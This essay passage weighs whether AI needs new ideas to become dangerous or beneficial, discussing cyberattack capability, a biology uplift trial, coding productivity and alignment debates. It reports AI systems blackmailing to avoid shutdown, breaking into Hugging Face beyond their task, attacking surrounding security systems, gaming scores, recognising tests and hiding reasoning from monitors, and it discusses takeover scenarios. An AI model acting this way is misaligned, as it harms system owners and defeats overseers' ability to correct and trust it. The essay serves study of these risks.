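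But some of the most important ideas look unimpressive in a small test. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. Neural networks did badly for decades on the computers then available, and an automated researcher in 1990 that judged every idea by a quick experiment might well have rejected them, the idea that mattered most. Testing every candidate at full scale would avoid this mistake, but no company can afford thousands of its largest training runs. Scores are also useful only for ideas whose benefits they can measure, which is one reason to treat automated alignment research separately.

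Whether AI can find the missing idea also depends on what the idea is. If Hassabis is right that current systems mainly lack abilities such as continual learning and better memory, they could still help to invent them. A model that forgets everything between tasks can propose a new kind of memory while a person or the software around it keeps notes. Sutskever emphasises that models learn inefficiently from examples, which is a more serious handicap because there are hardly any examples to learn from at the edge of a field.

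Deutsch's view leaves the least room for AI to find the missing ideas itself. He thinks the missing part is the ability to create explanations, which a researcher needs to explain how minds create them. If he is right, a system without that ability could find the answer only by blind search. Evolution found it that way, but over several billion years and across an entire planet.

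## What dangerous AI requires and what beneficial AI requires

Whether AI could find a missing principle matters less if its existing abilities are enough to do great harm or great good. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI doesn't have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, because "it just needs to surpass enough of them". But an AI that is already capable of great harm may need further abilities to be beneficial.

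Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI system answers questions about medicines and gets one answer in a thousand badly wrong. At a million answers a day, that is 1,000 dangerous answers, which no health service would accept. Another system tries to break into computers and succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. That is enough to make it dangerous, because after 3,000 independent attempts it has a 95% chance of having got in at least once.

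This comparison assumes that an attacker loses little by failing. Some harmful projects need a long series of steps to go right, so the attacker needs reliability as much as a hospital does. Benefit can also come from a single success, such as one promising drug found after a thousand failures. But the drug helps nobody until researchers test it, regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it, whereas a burglar doesn't need the victim's cooperation. This is one reason a weapon can arrive long before a peaceful use, as happened with fusion.

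### Breaking into computers

Computer security provides the clearest evidence that some dangers need no further progress. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

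Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it turned unknown flaws into working attacks.

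OpenAI made this classification itself, and a company can gain from making its product sound powerful. But the classification also led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to the model's best security skills, so it probably isn't just advertising.

Astra's much weaker results on realistic office tasks show that a model can be mediocre at office work and still be very good at breaking into computers. This danger can arise without anyone closing the gap between a crude AGI and human-level AI. The main things preventing harm are the safeguards around the model and the limits on who can use it. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Somebody who kept trying would get past these refusals fairly soon, which is why OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect misuse.

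Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Pachocki thinks there is now a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best available models. However, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair and the owners of the affected machines install it, and an attacker may need only one machine without the repair.

An AI can also do harm that no criminal asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Pachocki writes that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

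OpenAI later gave models the hardest tasks from the same test, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these trials and Astra in none. OpenAI ran the trials without its normal safeguards against cyberattacks, and it believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the July attack.

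These results show that a crude AGI can be dangerous, but "dangerous" can mean anything from an expensive break-in to human extinction. Pachocki also expects some future agents to pursue their own objectives and to bargain with people, trick them or blackmail them to get help. A successful break-in is only weak evidence that a current system could do all this well enough to escape human control for long.

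### Beginners in a laboratory

AI companies and governments also worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. By 2025, the best models outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do hands-on laboratory work.

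Researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used chatbots.

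The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected the chatbots to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that the chatbots helped a little. About 69% of chatbot users succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and a larger share of chatbot users reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled the results and estimate that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about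 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The trial doesn't show how dangerous the models of late 2026 are. Newer models may give better advice, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. A trained biologist might also benefit more than a beginner, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real attempt would have been harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

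In computer security, a model can carry out most of an attack itself, but in this trial a person had to do every physical step. One strong ability in a model is enough for harm only if the attacker already has everything else required for the attack, and the beginners in this trial mostly didn't.

### From more code to more useful software

Human work can delay benefits in the same way. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

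The study looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Output | Compared with using none of the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
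| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Developers still had to review the new code, decide what to include and prepare a version for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean extra AI output was useless without extra human effort, while a very high one would mean either could easily replace the other.

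A simplified version of their model shows how severe this bottleneck can be. Let X be the amount of AI-assisted code, H the human effort at the next stage, and Y the output of that stage, with all three starting at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of −3. If X and H also get equal weight, which is an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic easy, then

Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%. Better code-writing tools would then be almost useless unless the human stage also changed.

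New software also benefits no one if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a moderate rise in new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take longer to discover good ones, and these explanations can't be told apart with these data.

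The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for most of the benefit, and it measures quality only indirectly. A 30% rise in releases would also be impressive for almost any other tool. Still, anyone who estimated the benefit from the amount of code would have been far off.

Better engineering could remove some of these bottlenecks. For example, an agent could review and publish code as well as write it, but a company would be foolish to allow this unless it trusted the agent. The safeguards that a dangerous model needs also make it less useful. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Large and reliable benefits therefore depend heavily on alignment, meaning whether developers can make a system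 dependably pursue what they and its users intend.

### Finding and fixing faults

If alignment is an engineering problem, developers can solve it by testing models, finding faults and training them away. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a good case for this in *Alignment is not solved*. He was getting nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had started to cheat on programming tests and lie, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

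Anthropic measured misbehaviour with automated audits, in which one AI tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the model's behaviour. The results improved greatly over six months in 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. Leike writes that simple changes were surprisingly effective. His colleagues added some training examples and reinforcement-learning tasks to stop the kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail, and its rate in the audits fell to "essentially 0".

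A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found signs of this and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware that it was being tested. The model then became less aware of tests and also better behaved, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement.

AI systems can now do some of this repair work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents one fault at a time to reduce in a small language model. The ten faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and helping with harmful requests. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on a single chip. They then used the result to choose the next method.

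Each fault had three to five tests. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those tests, of the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest test. The evaluators rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, and kept one further test secret from the agents.

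For each fault, the best method improved results on the secret test, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is impressive, but an improvement can leave much of a fault in place. In comparisons on flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers covered. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

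In another experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found training data that raised the early version's score on the audits to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, although the audits covered only the same ten faults.

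All of this depends on a test that reveals the fault. Chen and colleagues note that agents can't fix a fault nobody has noticed, and that some faults may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. An agent that tried harder to deceive its supervisors might be much more difficult to catch.

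Errors that nobody notices could be worse than the cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake in it, even if none of them was trying to sabotage the work. People would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next system. A reader commenting on Leike's essay explains why extra AI reviewers may not help. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing an error, three independent reviewers would all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 10% of the time.

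Leike admits that nobody knows how to align a system so capable that people can't understand what it is doing. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that model can then work on the harder problem. This plan depends on early systems being capable enough to help and still simple enough for people to check.

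### Whether early systems would teach us the theory

Goertzel had proposed learning from early systems long before any existed. In a 2010 essay published by IEET, he criticised what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The idea was that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very likely end the human race.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. Any proof would need a precise mathematical definition of safety, and he didn't think people could turn their ordinary, shifting idea of safety into one. He proposed building early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their abilities. Theory and experiment would develop together, as they have in other sciences, and humanity could then decide whether to build anything more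 powerful. He was more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a sudden jump in machine intelligence.

Sixteen years later, Goertzel's expectation looks about half right. Experiments with early systems have produced useful techniques, but not yet the theory he expected to guide the next decision. Pachocki says that two of the most important alignment tools, training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, came out of general progress in AI. But he also says that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, meaning how their training will affect their behaviour in new situations. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

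### Why a fix might not last

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the missing theory could be fatal. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, according to their critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). Part of the book's argument, as Mind Matters (2025) summarises it, is that modern AI is "grown not crafted", so developers don't know what is going on inside it and can't control what it becomes.

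The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why testing can't fully make up for this. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them or to resist being changed, and the alignment has to hold once it is. They can test as much as they like before that point, but nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give the system enough power to kill everyone and see whether it does.

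Experiments on weaker models are therefore useful only as far as their results carry over to stronger ones. The conceptual advance that Yudkowsky and Soares think is missing would be an explanation of what happens inside these systems, good enough to predict their behavior in untested conditions. Without it, researchers who successfully repair weak models could be making the mistake Bar-Hillel described, in which early success leads people to underestimate how much work remains.

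Pachocki describes two ways repairs can fail. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the result depends on whether the model also behaves well in situations the training didn't cover. Or they can choose training data that makes a model behave well from the start, but further training on very hard goals may teach it to compromise its good principles whenever they make those goals harder to reach.

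One reasonable reply, suggested in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, is that there need not be one giant leap. An AI about as capable as a person could align a slightly more capable successor, much as people aligned it, and might invent better methods for doing so. This works well if progress is gradual and each system really is aligned, but a system that only appears aligned could pass its misalignment on to its successor.

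In a related criticism, a commenter on *The problem*, an essay from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, objects that the essay's argument relies on a very fast rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. If people had three years to work with systems near human level, the chance of disaster would be much harder to judge. An AI might also try to take control too early and fail, which would warn everybody. But as a reader of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, a system with a 10% chance of taking over is in a very different situation from one that could do it with confidence.

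Lawfare argues more broadly that the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to distrust a forecast of safety that extrapolates a long way from weak systems to strong ones, but those reasons aren't enough to support a confident forecast of doom.

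Ordinary engineering might also be enough without a deep theory. The Anthropic researcher Chris Olah has suggested that alignment might be no harder than building the steam engine. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* interprets this to mean that something like current training and testing could work all the way to superintelligence. The essay argues that even this could go fatally wrong if people lose control of an AI before they can fix its faults. Early steam boilers often exploded, but engineers survived to use the many lessons they learned when building the next boiler.

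### What a better-aligned model can tell us

Both sides can cite Astra's record. Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to advances OpenAI had long been working on. Astra's clean record in the test based on the Hugging Face attack supports his claim. People found a serious fault and the next model didn't show it, which is what someone who sees alignment as engineering would expect.

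But Pachocki also says that AI is "grown more than designed", and that OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He is losing confidence in one of its main safety tools. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model's written reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. This works less well as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning and solve more problems without writing it down.

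In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for being far better at this than its predecessor.

An engineer can reasonably say that the system worked, because tests caught the fault and the company withheld the model. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a fix failed to carry over from one version to the next, a much smaller step than the one to superintelligence. Both are right about the part they emphasise, but outsiders don't know what caused the fault or whether the two models faced the same tests. If OpenAI fixes GPT-6.1, that will be good evidence that developers can repair a fault they have found, but much weaker evidence that they will find every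 fault in time.

One of the two claims about engineering can therefore be true while the other is false. If known methods can make AI far more capable but can't align it, then engineering alone will get us to very dangerous AI but not to reliably beneficial AI. People who work on the systems have a similar worry. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

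Even a complete technical solution wouldn't guarantee the benefits, because a company has to be willing to use it. The steam-engine essay describes a leading developer that knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it fears a competitor will finish first. Pachocki wants outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards, and says no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

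The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the risk depends a great deal on how hard people try to reduce it. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he has written that international coordination and a large investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. That is still about one in 14, and reaching it would require cooperation that governments have not yet achieved.
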